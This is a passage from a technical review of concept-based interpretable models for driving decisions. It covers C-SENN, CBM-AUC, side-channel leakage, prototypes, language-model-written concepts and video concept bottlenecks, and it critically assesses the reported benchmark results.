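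| Distinct and steady | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Duplicates | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2 |
| Concept 1 changes under the mask | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | (1 − 0)² = 1 |

The Barlow Twins loss removes only the correlation between pairs of features, as *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) explains, so Sawada and Nakamura overstate its effect when they write that it ensures the independence of the concepts. Suppose two unrelated concepts are each present in half of the images, and a third is present when exactly one of the first two is, and absent otherwise. No two of the three are correlated, but any two determine the third.

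C-SENN's printed formula also omits a step from the Barlow Twins calculation in *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023), which subtracts each feature's average before comparing, as an ordinary correlation does. If one concept has the values 2, 3 and 4 in three images and another has 4, 3 and 2, their correlation is −1, because one rises exactly as the other falls. The printed formula gives +0.86. It therefore penalizes concepts for being active in the same images, which is not quite the same as being redundant.

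### Masked images

C-SENN makes the masked copies by using Faster R-CNN to find the objects in an image and replacing everything outside their boxes, apart from a narrow margin, with random noise. It uses these copies only in training, as positives in the supervised contrastive loss and as the second version of each image in the Barlow Twins loss. Both losses favor concepts whose values change little when the background is removed, which draws the concepts toward things people already have words for, such as cars, people, signs and traffic lights.

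The mask probably discourages concepts that don't depend on objects, a drawback that Sawada and Nakamura don't discuss. Some reasons for a driving decision, such as "solid line on the left" and "no lane on the left", depend on lane markings, which the driving footage behind BDD-OIA records separately from the object boxes. The mask turns a marking into noise unless the marking runs through the box around a car. A concept that follows lane markings would then change its value under the mask, and the Barlow Twins loss would penalize it. The same goes for "road is clear", which is about the absence of objects. The losses don't rule such concepts out, however. In some published examples, a few concepts respond to the entire image when the view is open and there are few obstacles, which Sawada and Nakamura compare with a human driver taking in the whole field of view.

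C-SENN learns without the 21 explanations, but its masks still depend on human labels, because Faster R-CNN learned to recognize objects from boxes that people drew. The action labels train the output and also determine which images count as alike.

### Results on BDD-OIA

Sawada and Nakamura gave C-SENN 21 concepts to match the number of human explanations. They set the weight of the supervised contrastive loss to 1, that of the stability loss to 0.01 and that of the Barlow Twins loss to 0.001. The F1 scores for the four actions were:

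| Action | Black box | Concept bottleneck | M-SENN | C-SENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.540 | 0.795 | 0.705 | 0.772 |
| Stop | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.727 | 0.744 |
| Turn A | 0.110 | 0.431 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Turn B | 0.151 | 0.483 | 0.385 | 0.469 |
| Mean F1 | 0.367 | 0.610 | 0.539 | 0.618 |

Turn A is captioned "right" in the C-SENN paper and "left" in the earlier M-SENN paper. Both papers give identical scores for the concept bottleneck and M-SENN, so one of the captions must be wrong.

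C-SENN's mean F1 is 0.079 above that of M-SENN, with clear gains on forward and both turns. This is the best evidence that the changes helped, but it doesn't show which one did. Sawada and Nakamura also trained a version with the supervised contrastive loss but without the Barlow Twins loss, and they published its saliency maps but not its accuracy. The comparison may also be slightly uneven, because the M-SENN scores match those in the earlier paper, where the concept layer for BDD-OIA had 30 units instead of 21.

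The lead over the concept bottleneck is only 0.008. C-SENN is ahead on stopping and on one of the turns, and behind on going forward and on the other turn. A difference this small cannot support Sawada and Nakamura's conclusion that C-SENN may find more suitable concepts than human annotators did, because the table gives one score per model and no range over repeated training runs. For the birds, they had trained each model three times and reported the spread. The result does support the claim that a model with no explanation labels can roughly match a bottleneck that needed 21 of them for every training image. The model in their earlier paper that combines labelled and unlabelled concepts had already reached 0.658. The black box in the table is too weak a baseline to show that concepts improve accuracy.

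Evidence from other images makes it more plausible that contrastive learning caused the gain over M-SENN. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built BotCL, a model that forms its own concepts and combines them with constant weights. They trained it once with a reconstruction loss and once with a contrastive loss that, like C-SENN's, treats images of the same class as alike.

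| Share of correct answers | Birds | ImageNet, 200 classes | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.731 | 0.786 | 0.988 |
| SENN | 0.642 | 0.673 | 0.985 |
| BotCL, reconstruction loss | 0.693 | 0.720 | 0.983 |
| BotCL, contrastive loss | 0.740 | 0.795 | 0.980 |

Reconstruction works about as well as contrastive learning on digits, because each stroke has a usual place. For example, the sharp corner of a 7 is nearly always at the top right. In photographs, a bird's wing can be anywhere in the frame, so a short list of concepts can't hold enough information to reconstruct the image, and trying to do so wastes concepts on details that don't matter for the answer. Street scenes are much more like the photographs in this respect.

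### Can people read the concepts?

Sawada and Nakamura also claim that C-SENN's concepts are easier to interpret than those of earlier models, and they support this with correlation matrices and saliency maps.

The correlation matrices show that C-SENN's concepts overlap little with one another, whether there are 10, 21 or 41 of them. The Barlow Twins loss is designed to reduce this overlap, so the matrices confirm that the training worked. They don't show whether a person could name the concepts, since meaningless patterns can also be uncorrelated.

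The concepts also correlate little with the 21 human explanations. Sawada and Nakamura see this as an opportunity, because a model might reveal useful concepts that the annotators left out. The correlation would also be low if the concepts had no simple meaning. A third possibility is that the human concepts are spread over several units, so that no single unit matches "traffic light is red" but a combination of four would. One can test for this by training a linear formula to predict the human labels from all the concept values together. Sawada and Nakamura did this for the birds with M-SENN and got an error of 0.053, against 0.031 for the concept bottleneck. They report no such test for C-SENN.

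The saliency maps are more suggestive. With the supervised contrastive loss, the bright areas shrank and concentrated on traffic lights and signs. Adding the Barlow Twins loss made them finer still. One concept responded to the right side of each object, which Sawada and Nakamura consider useful for deciding whether the car can go right. Another responded to the bottom of each object, which they consider useful for "forward" and "stop". The second interpretation is attractive because the point where a car or pedestrian meets the road indicates how far away they are. If the network had really formed such a concept, it would have added distance information that BDD-OIA's human-chosen labels lack.

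The maps show where a concept responds, but they can't alone establish what it responds to. A highlight along the bottom of every object fits "distance to the obstacle", but also "shadow under a vehicle" or "dark edge against gray asphalt". To tell these apart, one could vary the distance while keeping the shadow the same and see whether the concept's value changes. Sawada and Nakamura also found that many concepts responded to several kinds of object, which they name as a problem for future work. The maps also cover only half of a SENN's explanation. The other half is the weights θ(x), which the paper doesn't show, so a reader can't tell whether the "foot" concept counted for or against stopping in any given image.

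The main limitation is that the people who built the model also judged the maps. No outsiders evaluated the concepts, and nobody counted how many of the 21 had a recognizable meaning. Wang and colleagues ran such a study for BotCL. For each concept it had learned from the birds, 30 people saw images with the relevant region highlighted and chose phrases from a list to describe it, or "none of them". They found a suitable phrase 87 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for regions marked by hand and 21 percent for random scribbles. Pairs of participants chose exactly the same phrases 53 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the hand-marked regions and 20 percent for the scribbles. So concepts learned with a contrastive loss can be almost as easy to name as human ones, at least when there are 200 species with many visible parts in common. When there are only four actions,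 the contrastive loss does less to make a network separate one cause of stopping from another.

Sawada and Nakamura posted C-SENN in June 2022, and no one else appears to have retested it since. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) did the closest later work in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, building another contrastive SENN for photographs and drawings of everyday objects. They mention C-SENN but did not run it because, they say, its dependence on an object detector ties it to driving data. They altered images in standard ways instead of masking them, and treated the altered copies of one image as alike. This step used no class labels.

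They measured accuracy and consistency separately. For consistency, they took two images of the same class and divided the number of concepts the images shared by the number found in either image. On office objects, the original SENN averaged about 0.29, and a version of their model with losses that directly pull together the concepts of each class reached 0.65. Adding the contrastive loss raised accuracy in all 12 tests, by 1.6 points on average, but raised consistency only to about 0.67. In their model, contrastive learning therefore mainly improved accuracy, while the other losses had already made the concepts more consistent.

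Sinha and colleagues' comparison with older models is less dependable. They retested Sawada and Nakamura's model, which combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, and in all 12 office-object tests its accuracy matches the ordinary network's to one decimal place. That is hard to believe of two separately trained models.

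## What do unlabelled concepts add to labelled ones?

Unlabelled concepts need no annotation but, unlike labelled ones, may have no recognizable meaning. Before developing C-SENN, Sawada and Nakamura combined both kinds in the concept bottleneck model with additional unsupervised concepts (CBM-AUC).

"Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts" justifies combining labelled and unlabelled concepts by analogy with human judgment, citing the philosopher Michael Polanyi. People have explicit knowledge, which they can put into words, and tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot state. A driver who slows down near a parked van may mention the van afterwards, but the decision also depended on things the driver could not list. In the paper's model, CBM-AUC, the labelled concepts stand for explicit knowledge and the unlabelled ones for tacit knowledge. The analogy gives a reason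 to expect better decisions from the model, but it also implies that part of each decision will have no stated reason.

### How CBM-AUC combines the two

For BDD-OIA, the concept layer has 30 units. Training ties 21 of them to the human explanations and leaves the other 9 free. The score for an action is one weighted sum over all 30:

score = (θ₁c₁ + … + θ₂₁c₂₁) + (θ₂₂c₂₂ + … + θ₃₀c₃₀)

The first bracket contains the labelled concepts and the second the unlabelled ones. As in a SENN, a network computes the weights θ afresh for every image, 120 of them for the four actions. Training minimizes the losses of M-SENN and of the concept bottleneck together:

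loss = action loss + α × discriminator loss + β × stability loss + λ × (sum of the labelled-concept losses)

The first three terms involve all 30 units. Only the last term ties units to names, and it applies to the 21 labelled ones.

The model also limits how many unlabelled units are active at once. It keeps the k largest of their values and sets the rest to zero, so the designer does not have to tune a separate penalty. For BDD-OIA, Sawada and Nakamura chose to keep seven of the nine units (k = 7) as a balance between accuracy and sparsity. This hardly shortens the explanation, since a reader still has up to seven unlabelled values to consider besides the 21 labelled ones.

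### Scores on BDD-OIA

| F1 score | Concept bottleneck | M-SENN | CBM-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, mean | 0.610 | 0.539 | 0.658 |
| Actions, overall | 0.661 | 0.612 | 0.704 |
| Concepts, mean | 0.292 | 0.098 | 0.342 |
| Concepts, overall | 0.412 | 0.216 | 0.522 |

CBM-AUC has the best score in every row. Its lead over the concept bottleneck is mostly in the two turns, where F1 is higher by 0.094 and 0.068, compared with 0.008 for "forward" and 0.019 for "stop". This makes sense if the unlabelled units supply information that the labels lack. A red light is nearly enough to decide whether to stop, while going left depends on lanes and distances that the 21 explanations describe poorly or rarely. As in the C-SENN comparison, Sawada and Nakamura report no range over repeated runs.

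The higher concept scores are more surprising, because the bottleneck learned from the same 21 labels. Sawada and Nakamura think the extra units help to separate the two kinds of knowledge. Joint training can make labelled units encode information beyond their own concepts, and the extra units can hold that information instead. This is plausible but untested. The mean concept F1 is still only 0.342, so the labelled part of the explanation is often wrong, especially for rare concepts.

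The extra units also did not resolve the ambiguity in the "obstacle: car" image described earlier. The image permits three actions, but CBM-AUC predicted only "stop". Sawada and Nakamura say a person could hardly tell from that single frame that the other two were possible.

Changing the backbone, which extracts the image features that the concept layer uses, had a much larger effect than adding unlabelled concepts. When Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, replaced Faster R-CNN, CBM-AUC's mean F1 fell from 0.658 to 0.485 for actions and from 0.342 to 0.16 for concepts. The drop for actions is more than three times CBM-AUC's lead over the concept bottleneck. The swap changed the training data as well as the network, because this Faster R-CNN had already been trained to detect objects in BDD100K, the collection BDD-OIA comes from.

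### Adding and removing concepts on bird images

The tests on birds are more informative because they include repeated runs and vary the number of concepts. The ranges below are two standard deviations.

| Model | Labelled | Unlabelled | Share of wrong species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 112 | 0 | 0.199 ± 0.006 |
| M-SENN | 0 | 256 | 0.191 ± 0.003 |
| CBM-AUC | 112 | 16 | 0.183 ± 0.003 |
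| CBM-AUC | 112 | 144 | 0.177 ± 0.009 |

Most of the improvement came with the first 16 unlabelled units. Adding another 128 lowered the error by only 0.006, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

In another test, Sawada and Nakamura replaced randomly chosen labelled concepts in CBM-AUC with unlabelled ones, keeping the total at 112. For comparison, they removed the same labelled concepts from an ordinary bottleneck without replacing them. The bottleneck's error rose sharply, while CBM-AUC's changed only slightly.

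They also measured how well the units still matched the 112 human concepts. For each concept, they took the unit that correlated with it most strongly and squared the correlation, then averaged the squares over all the concepts. This average fell about as much in CBM-AUC as in the bottleneck. If the new units had relearned the missing concepts, such as wing color or beak shape, the average would have stayed high. The measure compares each concept with only one unit, so it would not detect a concept spread over several. Still, the model stayed accurate while people could recognize less and less of what it used. High accuracy in such a model is therefore not evidence that its named concepts explain its decisions.

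### Extra units or changing weights?

Besides its unlabelled units, CBM-AUC adds image-dependent weights and two loss terms to an ordinary concept bottleneck. Sawada and Nakamura did not test these changes separately. They treat CBM-AUC with 112 labelled and no unlabelled concepts as equivalent to an ordinary bottleneck, but by their own formula that model's weights would still change with the image. A simple test would give a bottleneck image-dependent weights but no unlabelled units.

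Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, later isolated the effect of extra units by adding 20 unlabelled ones to a bottleneck whose final weights are the same for every image. They tested it on a set of bird photographs and a set of animal photographs, first with all the labelled concepts and then with only 22 of the 112 bird concepts and 9 of the 85 animal concepts.

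| Percent correct | No extra units | 20 extra units |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, all concepts | 71.3 | 70.9 |
| Birds, 22 concepts | 49.0 | 64.4 |
| Animals, all concepts | 91.9 | 92.6 |
| Animals, 9 concepts | 68.4 | 91.9 |

Extra units helped greatly when labels were missing but hardly at all when the labels were complete. The full set of 112 bird concepts is complete, in that their true values determine the species. The improvement that Sawada and Nakamura found with all 112 may therefore come more from the changing weights or the additional losses than from the unlabelled concepts. The BDD-OIA labels are far from complete, so the unlabelled units probably contribute more there.

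Extra units can also help when the labelled concepts already contain all the information the task needs. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, consider a task where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum with constant weights gives the right answer in all four cases. If one extra unit stands for "the first but not the second" and another for "the second but not the first", their sum gives the right answer. The extra units carry combinations of the labelled concepts, which would be easier for a person to read if written as a rule.

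### The side-channel objection

Unlabelled units open a second route from the image to the action, which researchers call a side channel. Debot and Marra include both the unlabelled units of CBM-AUC and its image-dependent weights in the side channel, because nobody has matched either to a human meaning. A model's final sum can be easy to read and still leave the decision unexplained if its largest term is an unlabelled unit.

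In the earlier example of a red light in the glare, the labelled concepts gave "stop" a score of −0.7 because the model classified the light as probably green. Adding an unlabelled unit with a value of 0.9 and a weight of +2 raises the score to 1.1 and the probability of "stop" to 0.75. The car now correctly stops, but the labelled concepts still indicate that the light is probably green. An engineer who reads only those concepts would conclude that the car should have gone.

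Inspecting the unlabelled units does not necessarily show what drove a decision. Sawada and Nakamura made saliency maps for CBM-AUC and found that its unlabelled units combined several things a person would keep apart. One responded to a traffic sign, the signals and the cars in front. If such a unit contributes to a decision to stop, the reader cannot tell whether the signals or the cars were the reason. Sawada and Nakamura regard separating these mixtures as an open problem, and their later work on C-SENN did not solve it.

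Unlabelled concepts also make corrections by hand less reliable, as does giving the action predictor the image features. If an unlabelled unit has responded to a red shop sign that the model mistook for a red light, setting "traffic light is red" to zero leaves that unit unchanged. Sawada and Nakamura report no tests of interventions on CBM-AUC.

### The case for keeping it

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) cites CBM-AUC as an example of a bypass and argues that bypasses are often necessary. Nobody can foresee every concept a task will need, and a model that uses only an incomplete set of labels cannot be accurate. Its explanations are also incomplete, because the named concepts do not determine the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga prefers an accurate model with a partial explanation.

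The argument depends on whether the named concepts still matter once the model has another route. To make sure they do, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

intervention loss = error in the answer when all labelled concepts have their true values

The additional term rewards the model for making good use of correct concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga tested it on the bird task with only 22 labelled concepts, in a model with 500 unlabelled units and constant weights. The model correctly identified 73.3 percent of the birds, against 47.6 percent for a bottleneck without extra units, and predicted the labelled concepts almost as well. Correcting the concepts by hand further improved its accuracy, but had almost no effect without the additional term.

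Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five concepts with the largest weights for each species. On average, the model with 500 extra units shared 4.3 of the five with the plain bottleneck, while two plain bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. Without the intervention loss, the overlap was only 2.0. So the named concepts can have much the same importance in the model as in a plain bottleneck. But this comparison leaves out the 500 extra units, whose small weights can add up to a large influence. The plain bottleneck's accuracy suggests that the model needs its unnamed units to classify roughly a quarter of the birds correctly.

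A partial explanation of a driving decision may help an engineer find a misread traffic light. It is weaker evidence for an investigator who has to establish why a car did not stop, because the missing part may contain the reason.

### Measuring and limiting the side channel

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a side channel that a user can switch off. A small additional network estimates the unlabelled values from the labelled concepts alone, without the image. The user can then choose between a prediction that uses everything and one that the named concepts fully determine. They also define a completeness score:

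completeness = information about the answer in the labelled concepts ÷ information in the labelled concepts and the image together

If the concepts contain 0.6 bits of information about whether the car may go left, and the concepts and image together contain 0.8, the score is 0.75. A low score means that important concepts are missing from the list.

Debot and Marra object that completeness measures what the labelled concepts could explain, which may differ from what the model uses. A model could copy "traffic light is red" into an unlabelled unit and use the copy instead of the labelled concept. Its completeness would be high even though its labelled concepts played no part in the decision. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) aim to make the unlabelled units carry only information that the labelled concepts lack. This would prevent such copying, but the model could still rely heavily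 on that extra information.

Debot and Marra therefore measure reliance on the side channel directly. They replace its values with ones that do not depend on the image, such as their averages, and report the percentage of decisions that stay the same. They classify CBM-AUC in their scheme but do not test it. Testing it would mean holding all nine unlabelled concepts and all 120 weights constant. The 4,572 test images of BDD-OIA would be enough to estimate this percentage to within about two points.

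The models the researchers did test relied heavily on their side channels when trained only for accuracy, sometimes even when the labelled concepts were sufficient. The researchers then added a penalty for any difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. One model, with unlabelled units and constant weights, judged from photographs of faces whether a person was young. The penalty lowered its accuracy only from 84.94 to 84.75 percent, and the largest weights moved from unlabelled units to concepts such as gray hair. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, models with a simple weighted sum could not be accurate without relying on the side channel, because the sum of two digits is too complicated a function of the concepts for such a model.

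Marcou and colleagues tackle the problem of corrections that leave the unlabelled units unchanged. Their model learns how the scores of labelled and unlabelled units vary together, so that correcting one also adjusts the others:

change in unlabelled score = (covariance ÷ variance of the labelled score) × change in labelled score

If the covariance is half the variance, lowering the score for "traffic light is red" by 4 lowers the unlabelled unit's score by 2. In the shop-sign example, the correction would remove part of the unlabelled unit's influence. This works only if the model has learned a strong enough link between the labelled concept and the unlabelled unit and, when the side channel is large, was trained with the intervention loss. Without that loss, corrections still improved accuracy with 20 extra units but barely changed it with 500.

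A different approach does without unlabelled units. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to side channels because they let part of the prediction bypass the readable concepts. They first train a black-box classifier, then train the concept model to match that classifier's scores as well as the correct answers. This can teach the final layer to use its concepts better, but it cannot properly replace a missing concept. If no concept describes an obstacle's distance, the model still has no readable way to represent it.

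The balance between labelled and unlabelled parts may also shift as models grow. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained language models with labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a residual for anything the concepts didn't capture. Models trained with more computing power relied more on the concepts and less on the residual for their predictions. Driving models have far fewer labels to work with. BDD-OIA has 21, compared with more than 33,000 labelled concepts for these language models.

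### InAction's learned visual parts

Jing and colleagues also combine human explanations with features that nobody labelled, but their InAction model makes the unlabelled part easier to inspect. It learns 24 prototypes, six for each action. A prototype is a list of numbers that represents a small region of a street scene, such as a red traffic light. The model divides each image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and compares every cell with every prototype:

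similarity = ln [(distance + 1) ÷ (distance + ε)]

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A cell at a distance of 0.1 from the prototype scores about 2.4, and one at a distance of 2 scores about 0.4. The scores form a map for each prototype that shows where in the image something similar appears.

One action predictor takes all 1,176 similarity values and the 21 predicted explanations and computes a weighted sum for each action. Its weights are constant, unlike those of CBM-AUC, and each grid position has its own weight. In an example from Jing and colleagues, a red light near the top of the image counts against "forward" anywhere along that edge, but against "left" only in the top left corner. The 21 explanations do not record positions in this detail.

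Jing and colleagues use the training images that contain the closest matches to interpret three of the 24 prototypes as "red traffic light", "vehicle at right" and "vehicle at left". These are much clearer than CBM-AUC's mixture of signs, signals and cars. They are also close to explanations already on the human list, so they are weak evidence that the model found reasons the annotators had missed.

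InAction also has a large side channel, a second action predictor that works directly from the image features. The model adds this predictor's output to that of the first, so part of every decision depends on neither the prototypes nor the explanations. On BDD-OIA, InAction reached a mean F1 of 0.694 for actions and 0.347 for explanations, compared with CBM-AUC's 0.658 and 0.342. CBM-AUC has no such direct predictor, so InAction's higher action score does not show that prototypes are better than unlabelled units.

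Jing and colleagues tested the parts separately on PSI, a dataset of 110 driving videos in which the car can maintain speed, slow down or stop.

| Version | Share correct, overall | Share correct, averaged over actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes only | 0.510 | 0.333 |
| Prototypes, trained with human explanations | 0.693 | 0.688 |
| Explanation branch only | 0.708 | 0.652 |
| Full model | 0.734 | 0.722 |

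Jing and colleagues point out that neither branch alone matches the full model. The prototypes alone averaged 0.333, which is what a model would score by giving the same answer to every video, since it would get one of the three actions right and the other two wrong. Without human explanations, the prototypes seem to have learned nothing useful about the choice of action. Adding them to the explanation branch raised the average by 0.070, but that branch also predicts actions directly from image features, so the comparison doesn't isolate what prototypes add to labelled concepts.

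Another argument for unlabelled features, made by Jing and colleagues, is that a fixed list of 21 explanations cannot cover every street scene and that different annotators give different reasons for the same decision. In one of their BDD-OIA examples, a car is close by in the left lane, but the annotators did not mark it as an obstacle and allowed both "forward" and "left". InAction responded to the car and predicted only "forward". Jing and colleagues consider this the better answer, although it counts as an error against the labels.

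PSI's annotators explained the driving decisions in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list. Jing and colleagues split these explanations into short segments and used a language model to group segments with similar meanings into 29 categories, which they used as explanation labels. The categories were hard to predict, and InAction's mean F1 for them was only 0.223.

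## Where can driving concepts come from if nobody labels them by hand?

Labelling concepts by hand is slow, and networks trained without concept labels form concepts that are hard to name, so researchers have looked for other sources of named concepts. A language model can write them, vision software can do part of the labelling, and a planner that already drives may contain concepts that researchers can extract. None of these sources guarantees that a concept's name is accurate or that the driving decision depends on the concept.

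### Concepts written by a language model

In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023), Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3.5 to list situations that can occur in traffic. They began with general requests, then asked about weather, other road users, lane changes, highways and cities. They added human-written scene descriptions from nuScenes, a dataset of city driving, and removed duplicates by hand. This left 643 concepts, such as "clear skies" and "a pedestrian crossing".

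Nobody labelled any frames with these concepts. Instead, the researchers used CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and a fitting caption similar lists of numbers. The score of a concept in a frame is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

score = (image list · sentence list) ÷ (length of image list × length of sentence list)

If the image list is (0.6, 0.8), a sentence with the list (0, 1) scores 0.8 and one with (1, 0) scores 0.6. As with logits, an engineer who wants to correct a concept has no obvious number to enter for "yes".

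A Longformer, a network designed for long sequences, predicts the steering angle or the distance to the vehicle ahead from the scores of successive frames. Echterhoff and colleagues evaluated it with highway commutes around San Francisco and 250 nuScenes scenes, using about 25 of those scenes for testing. The table gives average errors, with distances in meters. GapFormer is an earlier model for cruise control, and the other rows all use the Longformer.

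| Input | Steering, highway | Distance, highway | Steering, nuScenes | Distance, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet features, GapFormer | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| CLIP features | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| Vision transformer features | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
| ResNet features | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| 643 concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| ResNet features and concepts | 0.37 | 2.43 | 0.97 | 4.80 |

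The researchers call the concept model competitive, which is fair for highway distance, where it beat every black box that used the same Longformer. But its highway steering error was the largest in the table, more than 20 times that of the ResNet features, and GapFormer beat it in all four columns. Some of the black boxes are also weak baselines. One had an average error of 26.5 meters on a test that excluded distances above 70 meters, which suggests that it had not learned the task.

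The comparison with CLIP is also odd, because the concept scores come from CLIP's image features but gave a much lower error on highway distance, 0.97 meters compared with 7.95 for the features. The scores can't contain anything about the frame that the features lack, but they may have made training easier.

With 100 concepts drawn at random from the full list, the highway errors fell to 0.27 for steering and 0.22 meters for distance. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the full list contains near-duplicates, such as "a pedestrian crossing" and "a pedestrian crossing crosswalk", and details too fine to see in small images. On nuScenes, however, 48 random concepts gave a distance error of 0.02 meters, and 300 gave 4.01 meters. An error of two centimeters is implausibly small for an image 224 pixels wide. Results that vary this much on about 25 test scenes cannot establish a best number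 of concepts.

Concepts from GPT-3.5 also seemed to work better than concepts adapted from human descriptions. With 270 concepts from each source, the distance error was 0.89 meters on the highway and 2.02 on nuScenes for GPT-3.5, compared with 1.77 and 3.93 for the human descriptions. But the human descriptions had a different purpose. One is "Wait at intersection, peds on sidewalk, bicycle crossing, jaywalker", and a single similarity score can't show which of these four things is in the picture.

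Crowd workers checked the names by watching short clips, 50 from each dataset, shown with the three concepts that the model most often ranked highest. A majority of the workers found at least one concept correct in 94 percent of the nuScenes clips and 90 percent of the highway clips. That standard is lenient, and the individual answers imply that about 58 percent of the concepts were correct on nuScenes and 52 percent on the highway. In another check, the descriptions of 81 percent of nuScenes scenes shared a content word with the scenes' top three concepts, but some of those concepts had been taken from nuScenes descriptions.

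Both checks test whether a concept is true of the scene, but the prediction may not depend on that concept. The Longformer also receives the car's previous speeds, steering angles and distances to the vehicle ahead. In steady traffic, the last distance is a good guess at the next one, so the model could be accurate while largely ignoring the concepts. Changing concept values by hand would test this, but Echterhoff and colleagues leave that to future work.

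Some of the explanations are also nearly circular. The concept model associated short following distances with "vehicles in close and medium proximity", which restates the short distance without explaining it. It associated long distances with "at night", which is more informative because a driver may well keep further back in the dark.

### Annotating video instead of single frames

Some reasons for a driving decision are visible only over time, as with the BDD-OIA image where the rider who mattered to the decision had already moved away. Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues therefore had people annotate whole clips for *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025). Their dataset, DAAD-X, contains 1,568 videos of 7 to 15 seconds, each showing one of seven maneuvers: going straight, slowing or stopping, turning left or right, changing lane to the left or right, or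 making a U-turn.

Annotators chose one or more of 17 explanations based on the road, such as "road is clear ahead on the left lane", and one of 15 based on where an eye tracker showed the driver looking. Ten annotators voted on unclear cases. After exchanging their work three times, the annotators found and corrected errors in fewer than 1 percent of the videos. BDD-OIA's crowd labels appear to have been checked less carefully, but this dataset is small. The road explanation "a left turn coming ahead" occurs 199 times, while a green light at an intersection ahead occurs only seven times with going straight, six with left turns and two with right turns.

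The researchers' Video Concept Bottleneck Model takes two videos, one of the road and one of the driver's view cropped to a circle around the point of gaze. A pretrained video network turns them into features for many small patches of space and time. The model then groups the patches into clusters, using a distance with three parts:

distance = α × difference in content + β × distance in the picture + γ × distance in time

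Patches that show the same traffic light in successive frames can be grouped into the same cluster. The model predicts the 17 road explanations from the clusters, and a linear layer predicts the maneuver from those explanations alone. The gaze explanations are not part of this bottleneck, so gaze affects the decision only through the cropped video.

| Video network | Correct maneuvers, no bottleneck | Plain bottleneck | Full model | Mean F1 for explanations, plain | Full model |
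|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 74.8% | 74.1% | 73.2% | 0.185 | 0.241 |
| MViTv2 | 64.0% | 63.3% | 69.7% | 0.243 | 0.292 |

The clusters improved the explanations with both I3D and MViTv2. On maneuvers, compared with the same network without a bottleneck, the full model scored 1.6 points lower with I3D and 5.7 points higher with MViTv2. The test set has only about 157 clips, so the differences amount to two or three clips for I3D and about nine for MViTv2. A third network, VideoMAE, fell from 72.5 to 67.0 percent with a plain bottleneck.

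As in any bottleneck, the model must predict the maneuver from its 17 units, but they can do this well even when they match the 17 explanations poorly. How well they match depends on λ, the weight of the explanation loss. When Karuppasamy and colleagues set λ to 0, the model still predicted 72.1 percent of maneuvers correctly. Maneuver accuracy was highest at λ = 0.1, at 74.3 percent, but the mean F1 for explanations was only 0.10. At λ = 0.5, the mean F1 rose to 0.24 and maneuver accuracy was 73.2 percent.

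Even the labels can reveal the maneuver that the model is supposed to predict, because annotators watched the maneuver before choosing reasons for it. For example, "a left turn coming ahead" is close to a description of what the driver is about to do.

Adding the cropped gaze video raised the maneuver accuracy of a plain bottleneck on I3D from 68.1 to 74.1 percent, and the mean F1 of its explanations from 0.09 to 0.19. But a self-driving car has no driver whose gaze it could use. The model predicts what a person will do, so its explanations give reasons to expect a maneuver but do not show why the driver chose it. The explanations also depend on the order of events, since shuffling the frames lowered MViTv2's accuracy on explanations more than its accuracy on maneuvers.

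### Letting vision software write the labels

*Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models* (Peng, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Virginia, automates most of the annotation. It uses a grounding model to find the part of an image that matches a phrase, and a segmentation model to mark which pixels belong to an object. A simple rule could then use a box around a car and an outline of the lane, for instance, to decide whether the car is in that lane.

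Peng combined the output of such models into concept labels for the data an existing driving model had been trained on, then used the labels to train a concept layer for that model. Changing the list of concepts means running the software again, not relabeling or collecting new footage by hand. Peng reports "similar or better accuracy than the original model". Engineers have also tried adding a concept layer to a planner in a real car.

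The labels can be only as accurate as the software that produces them. If a grounding model mistakes a red shop sign for a traffic light, the concept layer may learn the same mistake, and a test that uses labels from the same software will count it as correct. People would have to check at least a sample of the labels to catch such errors.

Automatic concept labels can also reveal the answer the model is supposed to predict. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined a method that labelled bird photographs with a grounding model, but looked for each concept only in photographs of the species it was supposed to describe. When they replaced the concepts with random words, the model still came close to black-box accuracy with only one or two concepts per prediction, because a concept that can be present in only one species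 is effectively another name for that species. Accuracy dropped substantially once the software looked for every concept in every image. The equivalent mistake in driving would be to look for red lights only in clips where the car stopped.

### Splitting a planner's activity into parts

A trained planner may already have formed useful concepts, but they are hard to find because a single number inside it often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It learns a set of directions and approximates the planner's internal activity as a weighted sum of a few of them:

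activity ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

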